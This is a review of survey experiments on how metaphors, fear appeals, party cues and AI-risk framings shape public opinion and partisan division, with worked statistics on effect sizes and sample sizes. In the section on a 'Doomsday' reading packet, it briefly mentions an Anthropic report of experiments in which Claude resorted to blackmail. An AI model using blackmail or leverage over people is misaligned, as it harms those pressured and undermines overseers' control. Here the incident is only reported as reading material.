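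Brugman and colleagues couldn't compare the left with the right because too few of the 91 experiments recorded people's political preferences. These experiments therefore can't show whether metaphors polarize people.

### Violent metaphors and division

Kalmoe, Gubler and Wood (2018) tested that question directly in *Toward Conflict or Compromise?*, using two large survey experiments with a varied sample of Americans. Democrats and Republicans read political statements about policy and then said how much they supported the policies. Some statements used mildly violent metaphors such as "fight" and "battle", while others used words such as "work" and "effort".

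Only partisans with aggressive personalities shifted. Aggressive Democrats and aggressive Republicans each held more firmly to their own party's positions, so they ended up further apart on the issues. The researchers suggest that aggressive language brings out aggression in people who are prone to it, which makes them less willing to compromise. This is evidence of issue polarization, not affective polarization. The equation from the first section needs a message × party × aggressiveness term to capture it.

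The size of the effect is unclear. *All is fair in love and war*, a press release from Brigham Young University, where Gubler and Wood worked, gives it as "20 percent" without defining the figure. If two groups start 30 points apart, a 20% increase would widen the gap to 36 points, but an increase of 20 percentage points would widen it to 50. Kalmoe suggested in the release that politicians could send such language only to their own supporters, for instance by email. That would avoid provoking the other side, but it could still harden the supporters' positions.

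These metaphors describe politics itself as combat, so findings about them may not fully apply to other frightening images. A war metaphor can also name an enemy that both parties share. Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025), in *The climate battle in America*, compared the effects of a text about "the war against climate change" and a plain one on 63 liberal Democrats and 63 conservative Republicans. The war text frightened both groups, Republicans more than Democrats, but it changed attitudes to climate action mainly among Democrats. Aggressive people supported climate action less to begin with, but aggressiveness did not predict who changed their mind.

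If Democrats already supported climate action more, this pattern would widen the gap between the parties without reducing Republicans' support. It also shows that a message can frighten people without persuading them. But 126 participants is a small sample for comparing parties, so the difference should be tested in a larger one.

Some political messages are meant to offend opponents. *Love Him for the Enemies He Has Made* (2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,742 American conservatives. The participants saw inflammatory pro-gun messages as offensive to liberals, and the more they disliked Democratic politicians, the better they thought of whoever had produced the messages. The researchers propose that insulting the other side signals that a politician is unlikely to compromise with it later. This would explain why people keep using images that annoy their opponents and persuade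 none of them. Because the experiments included only conservatives, they can't show how liberals would react.

### Fear

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing a threat. Most research on fear appeals concerns health, such as smoking and cancer screening. According to a leading theory by the communication scholar Kim Witte, people first judge whether the threat is serious and could affect them. If so, they judge the efficacy of the recommended action, meaning whether it would work and whether they could carry it out. In this theory, people try to reduce the danger if they think they can do something about it. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear, for example by denying the danger or avoiding the subject.

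*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with a total of 27,372 people. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction, with an average effect size of d = 0.29. They worked better when they told people that they could take the recommended action or that it would help, described the threat as severe and likely, and asked for a single action rather than a repeated one. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

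*Threatening communication*, another meta-analysis, used much stricter criteria. It included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behavior, which left six studies. In those, a stronger threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31). The two results are compatible if fear can change what people think without getting them to act. Six studies are limited evidence that high efficacy is necessary, but behavior is the outcome that campaigners usually want to change.

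Climate researchers have found that dire warnings can backfire. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011) argued that such warnings threaten the belief that the world is basically fair, because they describe disasters that will strike innocent people. Someone who holds that belief strongly can protect it by doubting the warning. In their first experiment, 97 students read an article on global warming that ended either in catastrophe or with possible solutions. Students who believed strongly in a just world became more skeptical after the catastrophic ending and less skeptical after the hopeful one. In the second, 45 people unscrambled sentences and then watched a frightening video. Those whose sentences had described the world as just were more skeptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

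These experiments were very small, and a far larger one had more mixed results. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 kinds of message or exercise on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The one designed to cause negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information the most, by 12.1%. Imagining climate change as close to home increased belief in it the most, but by only 2.3%. None of the 11 increased the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several reduced it. The benefits were largely limited to people who weren't already climate skeptics.

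So there is little reason to expect that frightening messages generally make people reject a danger. But a campaigner who judges a frightening message by its shares may badly overestimate how much it changed beliefs or behavior.

### What people share

On social media, people have to share a message before others see it, a step that survey experiments leave out. William Brady and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, examined 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each word expressing both emotion and a moral judgment was associated with about 20% more retweets, and the tweets spread more within liberal and conservative networks than between them. Such a message may therefore spread widely but still reach mainly people who already agree with it.

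Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn (2021) challenged the result in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*. They built a deliberately absurd model in which the letters X, Y and Z made tweets spread, and the model with moral-emotional words performed no better. They argued that huge, noisy datasets make it easy to find meaningless correlations. Brady and Jay Van Bavel later pooled many datasets and again found a positive link, though a smaller one. Even a dependable link wouldn't prove that the words cause the sharing, since people may use stronger words about events that would have spread anyway.

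Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, studied about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organizations and members of Congress. Each additional word referring to the opposing party or its politicians was associated with 67% higher odds of a post being shared, a link several times stronger than the one for moral-emotional words. On Facebook, posts about opponents also drew more "angry" reactions. These data are also correlational, and they describe the audiences of partisan accounts rather than the public. But they suggest that people who post for attention have an incentive to write about their opponents.

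### Party cues

An argument may matter less than who makes it. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen described a generous welfare program to some liberal and conservative students and a strict one to others. When he gave no party cue, liberals preferred the generous program and conservatives the strict one. When he told them which party supported the program, they followed their own party whatever the program contained. The students denied that their party's position had influenced them, but they thought party positions would influence others, especially their opponents.

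In two experiments reported in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John Bullock found that people who received a substantial amount of information about a policy responded to that information at least as much as to party cues. People may rely on party cues mainly when they know little else, as most people do about a new or technical subject.

### Predictions for AI

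None of these researchers tested messages about AI, so their findings only support predictions about the AI debate. The predictions about how party supporters will respond also depend on whether their parties have taken clear positions on AI for them to rally behind.

| Source | Prediction for AI | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky; Brugman and colleagues | If the facts stay the same, replacing one image with another moves opinion by a few points at most. | A large shift from one changed image, in a large sample |
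| Steen and colleagues | Reading about the danger at all raises concern more than the choice of image does. | A plain account has no effect and a vivid one does |
| Kalmoe and colleagues | Talk of a "battle" over AI moves aggressive partisans toward their own party's position. | The same effect in both parties, whatever people's personality |
| *Love Him for the Enemies He Has Made* | Mocking a rival camp makes a speaker more popular with people who dislike that camp. | Those people think no better of the speaker |
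| Tannenbaum and colleagues; *Threatening communication* | Warnings raise concern, but change behavior mainly when they offer something people can do. | A warning without a remedy produces as much action |
| Feinberg and Willer | Warnings without hope make people who believe in a just world doubt the danger. | Those people become as concerned as everyone else |
| Rathje and colleagues | Posts that attack another camp spread further than posts about AI itself. | Equal sharing for equally prominent accounts |
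| Cohen; Bullock | Once party leaders disagree about AI, poorly informed voters follow their own side. | Voters ignore the cue even when they know little |

Two of these predictions conflict. Feinberg and Willer's theory implies that a bleak warning without a remedy would lower concern among some readers, while the fear-appeal research by Tannenbaum and colleagues implies that it would raise concern, though less than a warning with a remedy would. An experiment could test which is right by measuring how strongly people believe in a just world, then showing each person a hopeless warning about AI, the same warning with a workable remedy, or no warning.

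## Controlled experiments on AI risk framings

Several research teams have run experiments like this with messages about AI itself. Most studied how a message affects the average reader, and few asked whether the effect differs between Democrats and Republicans.

### Extinction headlines and immediate harms

The largest experiments test the distraction hypothesis, the claim by Bender and other critics that talk of extinction draws concern away from immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three studies conducted between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. All 10,800 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the studies, recording their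 hypotheses before collecting the data.

Each study had four groups. Three read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about either existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. The fourth read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. Not every study included every question.

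The table gives the effects of the existential risk headlines, compared with no headlines.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
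| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted P is stricter because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about three or four would pass by chance even if all were false.

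The headlines modestly raised fears of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Only one of the seven estimates for concern about immediate harms is negative, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts that the headlines would lower that concern.

In Study 2, people who had read headlines about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. Study 3 had a larger sample, and its estimate was +0.11, with a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. A simple average of the two estimates is about −0.16, so a small fall in perceived impact is still possible. But the headlines in Study 2 also seemed, if anything, to make immediate harms look more likely, so it isn't clear that overall concern fell even in that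 study.

In Study 3, people also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. They rated the two kinds of harm about equally on impact, which is strange if they took "existential" literally. Perhaps many people rate anything very bad near the top of a ten-point scale.

This is strong evidence against the idea that warnings of extinction make readers care less about immediate harms. But the distraction hypothesis can also apply to newspapers, legislators and funders, whose space, time and money are limited. A minister who spends a year on extinction may have no time for deepfakes, even if voters worry about deepfakes as much as before. Survey experiments on the public can't test for this effect. The surveys also named the immediate harms when asking about them, so they would have missed readers who had stopped thinking about deepfakes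 until the question reminded them.

### Human-like wording

Critics of the language around AI object to ordinary verbs as well as to monster metaphors. If a journalist writes that a model "thinks" or "decides", readers may believe it has a mind and trust it too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), including Bender, tested this in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* with 954 people, mostly from South Africa and the United Kingdom.

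Participants saw eight pairs of invented products, such as two drones or two legal advisers, and chose the product in each pair that they would trust more. One product in each pair, picked at random, was described in human-like wording and the other in plain wording. Participants chose the product with the human-like description in about 51% of the 4,985 choices about personal trust, which is close enough to an even split to be chance.

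The wording did seem to matter for some products. People preferred the human-like descriptions of personal assistants and recommendation systems, but the plain description of a legal program called Judy. Plain wording also caused misunderstandings. One participant trusted a product more because it "doesn't use neural networks", but the plain description had only left out the term.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used longer texts and asked about more than trust. The researchers gave Americans seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Each set came in an anthropomorphic and a non-anthropomorphic version with the same content. For example, nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" in one version, and nobody understands "the mechanisms behind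 them" in the other. Participants answered questions before and after reading. The researchers dropped anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, which left 815 people, including 97 who read a fifth packet of warnings.

Hou and colleagues wanted to know whether the wording had no effect, which an ordinary P value can't establish. A high P value may mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find one. They therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results:

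BF₁₀ = P(data | the wording has some effect) / P(data | the wording has no effect)

A Bayes factor of 4 means that the data are four times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none, and a factor of 1/4 means the reverse. Hou and colleagues treated values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive, values above 10 as strong evidence for an effect, and values below 1/10 as strong evidence against one. A Bayes factor isn't the probability that a hypothesis is true, because that probability also depends on how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand.

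To calculate one, researchers have to say what they mean by "some effect". Hou and colleagues assumed that effects follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation τ of half a point for questions on a five-point scale. If a study finds a difference of exactly zero, with standard error SE, the factor in favor of no effect is:

BF₀₁ = √(1 + τ²/SE²)

A larger study has a smaller standard error, so a finding of zero is stronger evidence of no effect. For example, people who read about language models became 0.13 points more positive about AI's effect on society, whichever version they read. The Bayes factor in favor of the wording having no effect was 6.6. That implies a standard error of about 0.076, so the wording is unlikely to have shifted this answer by more than about 0.15 points in either direction. Halving τ lowers the factor to 3.4, because the rival hypothesis then predicts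 smaller effects, which are harder to distinguish from zero.

Hou and colleagues' combined results for the two technologies favored no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other, whether AI will be as good as human teachers. This fits the prediction from the crime experiments that changing a few words without changing the facts has little effect. But neither team tested the effect of reading such wording every day for years, and human-like verbs are much less vivid than a tentacled monster.

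### A packet of warnings

The fifth packet, which Hou and colleagues called "Doomsday", contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times article about Hinton leaving Google, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on experiments in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail. One passage compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons.

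Readers of this packet became more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favor of a change) and lost some confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37). The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more afraid of losing control of AI, and it favored the hypothesis that their overall expectations about AI replacing human workers did not change.

These results compare the same 97 people before and after reading, without a control group that read nothing. The lack of a control group matters because the questions about safety testing and loss of control also changed. Before reading, people said whether they agreed that AI can influence opinions, which is easy to accept. Afterwards, they said whether humans might become unable to turn AI off, a much stronger claim. Because the packets were assigned at random, the neutral ones can serve as a rough comparison.

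| Average change on a five-point scale | Doomsday packet | Four neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Safety testing works | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

By this comparison, the warnings had a somewhat larger effect on the first two outcomes than Hou and colleagues reported. They probably also raised fears of losing control. Agreement fell in every group as the questions became more extreme, but it fell least among those who had read the warnings. The comparison isn't perfect, because the comprehension test removed 3% of the people who read the warnings but 19% of those who read one of the neutral packets.

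Hou and colleagues also asked people to describe a conversation with a chatbot and counted the human-like phrases. They report "strong evidence" that the warnings led people to use more of these phrases, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own standard.

### Sentences, pictures and whole articles

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment conducted in March 2020 with a nationally representative sample of 1,936 Americans. All participants read a definition of AI. Some also read a sentence saying that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some read one saying that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", and some read both. The researchers called the negative sentence the "Pandora's box" frame, but participants never saw that phrase, so the experiment tested a plain statement of danger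 rather than the metaphor.

On a 0-to-4 scale, support for AI averaged 2.59 among people who read the positive sentence, 2.50 among those who read no sentence and 2.41 among those who read the negative one. Only the difference between the positive and negative groups was statistically significant, and it was small (d = 0.17). People who read both sentences averaged 2.55.

Participants were also randomly assigned to see pictures of ordinary virtual assistants, friendly robots, menacing film AIs such as the Terminator, or no pictures. The pictures had no clear effect of their own, but they did change the effect of the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the negative sentence, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Siri and Alexa with the positive one. These are the extremes of 16 combinations, so some of the difference is probably due to chance.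 The result still suggests that people need words to interpret a frightening picture. The shoggoth usually comes with labels or an explanation, so its effect may also depend on the accompanying text.

Whole articles seem to have larger effects. In an American experiment from May 2024, participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, while a control group read only a definition. The negative article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, and the positive one raised it by 0.24. The drop was about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly four times the effect of the negative sentence in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment. The negative article also increased support for federal regulation (by 0.21 points) and reduced trust in science to solve problems (by 0.22).

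This experiment has two weaknesses. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't apply this test to the control group, which had no article to read. The groups that read an article therefore contained a higher proportion of patient people, which may account for part of the difference. The negative article was also mostly about jobs, surveillance, medical errors and schools, so the result doesn't show how a warning of extinction would affect readers.

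Results from Germany were more modest. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of framing and identity cues in science communication*, had 862 people read a news article about a chatbot that gave patients better answers than doctors did. People trusted AI more when the article stressed progress than when it stressed risk. In a second experiment, 868 people read a different article and then talked to a chatbot about an unrelated subject. The article affected their opinion of the chatbot only indirectly, through fear, which was lower among people who read the version that stressed progress.

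### Fear and hope

Fear-appeal research and climate research have reached different conclusions about the effect of bleak warnings, and one study comes close to testing that effect for AI. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna Roniger, describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Three groups each read a different article on how AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by getting out of control. One article covered only the risks, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. A control group read no article.

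The frightening article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one. Among those who read the frightening article, 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. The bleak warning therefore raised concern on average, as the fear-appeal research predicts. It may still have put off some readers with a strong belief in a just world, whose reactions might not show up in an average.

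All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. People who read either the purely frightening or the purely hopeful article were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or talk to someone about the risks.

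Roniger also tried to explain these effects. Fear seemed to increase support for regulation, but so did the belief that regulation would work, and people found the frightening article less credible. These explanations are less certain than the effects because the articles were assigned at random but people's level of fear was not. A commenter also pointed out that the study used only one article for each emotion, so other differences between the articles may have affected the results. Roniger advises caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

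### The arms race, the shoggoth and the parrot

One experiment came close to directly testing the effect of comparing AI development to an arms race. The Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then part of Oxford University, included it in a nationally representative survey of Americans. The Center's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains that all respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a short news article. One version quoted a security official who wanted the United States to stay ahead. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk that the race would lead to a catastrophic war. A third made the same point by quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all.

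Only the article with Musk clearly changed people's views. It reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI, by 27% according to the Center. None of the articles clearly changed support for cooperation with China. One clear result out of six might be due to chance, and it is odd that Hawking's warning about the same war had no clear effect. But people may also respond to Musk in particular.

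Even the control group read about an "arms race", so the experiment compares arguments about the race and can't measure the effect of the phrase itself. Measuring it would require a second control group that read about "competition" between the two countries.

None of the experiments in this section used the shoggoth or the phrase "stochastic parrot". The film villains come closest to the shoggoth. The tests of human-like wording come closest to the parrot, since Bender and her colleagues also worried that people see a mind behind fluent text. But these tests varied how human AI sounded, whereas "stochastic parrot" also mocks it. Researchers could test the shoggoth directly and cheaply by explaining how companies train a chatbot, illustrating the explanation with either the masked monster or a plain diagram, and comparing readers' answers to questions about AI risk.

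### Could these experiments have detected division?

To tell whether a message widened the gap between the parties, researchers need to estimate the interaction, b3 in the equation from the first section. A short calculation shows how many participants this requires.

Suppose that N people take part. Half of them see the message, and each half contains equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The average effect is the difference between two groups of N/2 people. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so it combines the averages of four groups of only N/4. If individual answers have a standard deviation of s, the standard errors are:

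- Average effect: √(2 × s²/(N/2)) = 2s/√N
- Interaction: √(4 × s²/(N/4)) = 4s/√N

An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance threshold if the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors. With 2,400 people, that is 0.11 standard deviations for an average effect and 0.23 for an interaction. Detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, and 16 times as many if the interaction is half as large.

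In Study 3 by Hoes and Gilardi, about 2,400 people read either the existential risk headlines or nothing. The reported results imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 points on the five-point scale, so the smallest difference between the parties' effects that the study could reliably have detected was about 0.27 points. The headlines raised fear by 0.25 points on average, but the effect could have been 0.35 points among Democrats and 0.15 among Republicans, and the study would have had only about an even chance of detecting that difference.

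The next table applies the same calculation to the other experiments, assuming an even split between the two parties. This assumption is generous because real samples include independents.

| Comparison | People | Smallest detectable interaction (standard deviations) | Results by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, Study 3: existential risk headlines or none | 2,400 | 0.23 | None in the article |
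| Mock news articles: negative or none | 2,207 | 0.24 | Demographic differences left to future research |
| Bingaman and colleagues: negative or positive sentence | 994 | 0.36 | Tested, with no party interaction among the significant results |
| Hou and colleagues: human-like or plain wording | 718 | 0.42 | Party recorded, but no comparison reported |
| Roniger: frightening article or none | 600 | 0.46 | Differences in overall views only |

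Among the researchers in the table, only Bingaman and colleagues report testing for an interaction with party, meaning whether the messages affected Democrats and Republicans differently. Democrats had more favorable views of AI than Republicans, but the researchers don't list party among the characteristics that changed the effect of the text or the pictures. This is weak evidence that the messages didn't divide the parties, because the sentences differed in their effect by only 0.17 standard deviations. Even if that whole difference had come from one party, a test with this sample size would have missed the interaction more than one time in five.

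In the same tests, the effect of the text did vary with gender and with how often people attended religious services. Bingaman and colleagues ran 15 tests of this kind and list five significant results, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. They don't say whether frequent or infrequent worshippers reacted more strongly, but such a difference could separate the religious camp on the American right from other Republicans.

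In Hou and colleagues' study, 43% of participants were or leaned Democratic and 26% were or leaned Republican. If the same shares held among the 97 people who read the warnings, only about 25 of them were or leaned Republican, far too few for a useful comparison.

Roniger does mention that the parties differed, with Republicans seeing a higher risk from AI but being less supportive of regulating it. This gap in overall views (b2) may have existed before anyone read an article, so it doesn't show that the articles widened it. It does suggest that a warning could bring the parties closer on how dangerous AI is without bringing them closer on what the government should do.

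Detecting an interaction of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 12,500 people. That sample is large but feasible, since the FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement* (2026) describes research on messages about AI with 8,255 American adults. Asking people the same question before and after the message reduces the number needed. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first improves precision about as much as doubling the sample.

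Hoes and Gilardi gave all their headlines the same style so that only the content would differ. The headlines carried no party cues, and a larger sample wouldn't make up for that. Outside an experiment, a warning about AI may come from a senator or a partisan television channel, and people may react to the source. Researchers could test this by attributing the same warning to a Democrat, to a Republican or to nobody.

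None of these teams reported whether a message made people dislike the other party or the people on the other side of the AI debate. That would be easier to find out, because it requires only the message's average effect on the thermometer gap, and 2,400 people would be enough to detect a change of 0.11 standard deviations.

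## Message tests: which AI warnings people say would move them

Academic experimenters usually want to know whether a warning changes people's minds. Campaigners need to choose which of several sentences to put on a leaflet, so their tests mostly compare messages with each other rather than with no message.

### How campaigners test messages

The simplest message test is to ask people whether they agree with a statement. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* used this method with American voters. They split almost evenly on a passage by Andreessen that calls developing AI a moral obligation (32% agreed and 31% disagreed). One of the two most popular statements warned that AI works against "the working man".

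In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which phrases persuade them or put them off. An A/B test is a survey experiment that compares two versions of a message. Some advocates now test messages on simulated audiences instead of people. Safe to Say's *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here’s how* describes using 17 such audiences, made up of simulated journalists, policymakers' staff and members of the public, to screen out bad messages before real people see them.

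A survey experiment with a control group measures whether a message changes people's minds. Asking people which message would move them only collects their predictions, which may be poor. In the crime experiments, hardly anyone said the metaphor had influenced them, and the students in Cohen's study followed their party while denying that they did.

### Eighteen warnings in competition

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans to make such predictions on 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction.

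They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times in total. A simple way to score a message is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

Suppose 100 people see the same four messages once.

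| Invented figures | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +0.35 |
| Children | 30 | 10 | +0.20 |
| Weapons | 15 | 30 | −0.15 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

MaxDiff keeps people from calling everything important, as they often do on rating scales. But each question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores always add up to zero and some message has to come last. Imagine that Dana has a 90% chance of signing a petition after reading about jobs and a 75% chance after reading about extinction, while for Eli the chances are 8% and 2%. They would give the same MaxDiff answers, even though the extinction message works well on Dana and hardly at all on Eli.

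An average score can also hide a committed minority. In the table, ten people found the extinction warning most compelling. An organization that needs a few dedicated volunteers may care more about those ten than about the 50 who ranked it last.

In the real test, warnings about jobs scored highest, followed by warnings about children. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest.

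The ranking of themes varied somewhat with age. People over 65 with adult children responded most strongly to the messages on children and jobs. Inequality did best among people aged 25 to 34, and mental health among those aged 35 to 44. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract's claim that it was the worst theme "across all demographics" is too strong. The messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people, which is the only difference by vote that Trippenbach and colleagues discuss.

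That difference doesn't show that warnings about weapons would divide the parties. The scores add up to zero among Trump voters and among Harris voters separately, so they would look the same even if every message moved one group twice as much as the other. Trippenbach and colleagues also describe children's safety as a concern of both parties. They found that the three messages about children had the least varied scores, but this means that those messages did about as well as one another, not that the two parties agreed about them.

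Three messages is a small sample for a whole theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality, scored badly enough to pull down the theme's average. Without it, mental health would have scored about zero. A weak sentence about extinction could have lowered that theme's average too.

The ranking may also be a poor guide to which warnings lead people to act. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Warnings about jobs, which ranked first, may therefore produce fewer petitions than their score suggests.

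The researchers have a stake in the results. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, and the others for the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They want to mobilize the public and argue that campaigns about everyday harms can lead to safety testing and audits that also reduce catastrophic risks. However, they say early warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish for that theme to do poorly.

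### Why extinction might come last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. One is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people protect themselves by dismissing the reminder or holding more tightly to what they already believe. A book title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) might therefore attract readers' attention and then put them off.

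People also underestimate exponential growth. If you put one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard and double the number on each square after that, the 64th holds more than nine quintillion grains. AI that helps build better AI could improve in a similar way, which someone who expects steady progress will find unrealistic.

The remaining explanation is that people engage more with things they can relate to their own lives. Any parent can imagine losing a child, but nobody has experience of an AI takeover to draw on.

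Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they took these explanations from other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. Avoidance of death fits their results poorly, since warnings about weapons of mass destruction also bring mass death to mind and did better than warnings about extinction. It also fits poorly with Roniger's experiment, in which a frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk. If people underestimate exponential growth, warnings about jobs should be weaker too, because many of those also depend on rapid progress. The lack of a personal connection is a more convincing explanation because it can account for both the top and the bottom of the ranking.

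A simpler explanation is that people may pick the message about jobs because they think AI is more likely to take their job than to cause human extinction, whatever they feel about death. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which most people consider an AI catastrophe unlikely.

Their suggestion that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable" of engaging with warnings of extinction seems too strong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation about the book at Harvard. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or severely disempower humanity if nobody restrained its development rose from 50% before the event to 70% after. People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates more. The survey had no control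 group, and an audience that starts at 50% is hardly typical, but it included newcomers who engaged with the argument and took it seriously.

### What people searched for

Trippenbach and colleagues also cited worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement, but even then they were rare. The international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November made little difference. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, when the press covered the deaths of a Belgian man and the American teenagers Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, respectively. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the coverage of Raine's death.

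The timing suggests that a story about one child can interest more people in regulation than a warning about human extinction. But search data measure curiosity, and the results depend heavily on which phrase is tracked. Someone who had just read the extinction statement might have searched for Hinton's name or "will AI kill us" instead. Google Trends also scales searches to the highest point on the chart, so one very large peak makes everything else look close to zero.

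Searches for "AI extinction" also rose slightly in August 2025, which Trippenbach and colleagues dismiss as a side effect of the interest in suicide. But if they are right about the cause, news of an immediate harm led some people to look up extinction. That would support their hope that concern about one danger can spread to another.

### Trials that measured more than preference

The research group Social Change Lab came closer to measuring action in a British trial of 3,467 adults in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, summarizes the results. On an index of willingness to act, messages about environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

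The Lab's earlier funding proposal on the website Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a design in which different people see different harms. This avoids the main weakness of MaxDiff, because nobody has to pick a worst option. Extinction still came last, which makes its low ranking more credible. But jobs did only moderately well, and the top theme was one that Trippenbach and colleagues hadn't included. A theme's rank clearly depends on the other themes tested, and perhaps on the country.

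A score of exactly 100 suggests that the Lab scaled the index to the highest-scoring harm. If so, the 14 for extinction is relative to that harm and doesn't mean that only 14% of people would act. The petition figure covers all participants together, so we can't tell from it which harm led them to sign.

The post also compares a London protest in February 2026 by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, with a petition that stopped a data center in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people joined the protest, and more than 1,800 signed the petition. This is weak evidence about the two messages, because signing a petition takes far less effort than going to a protest.

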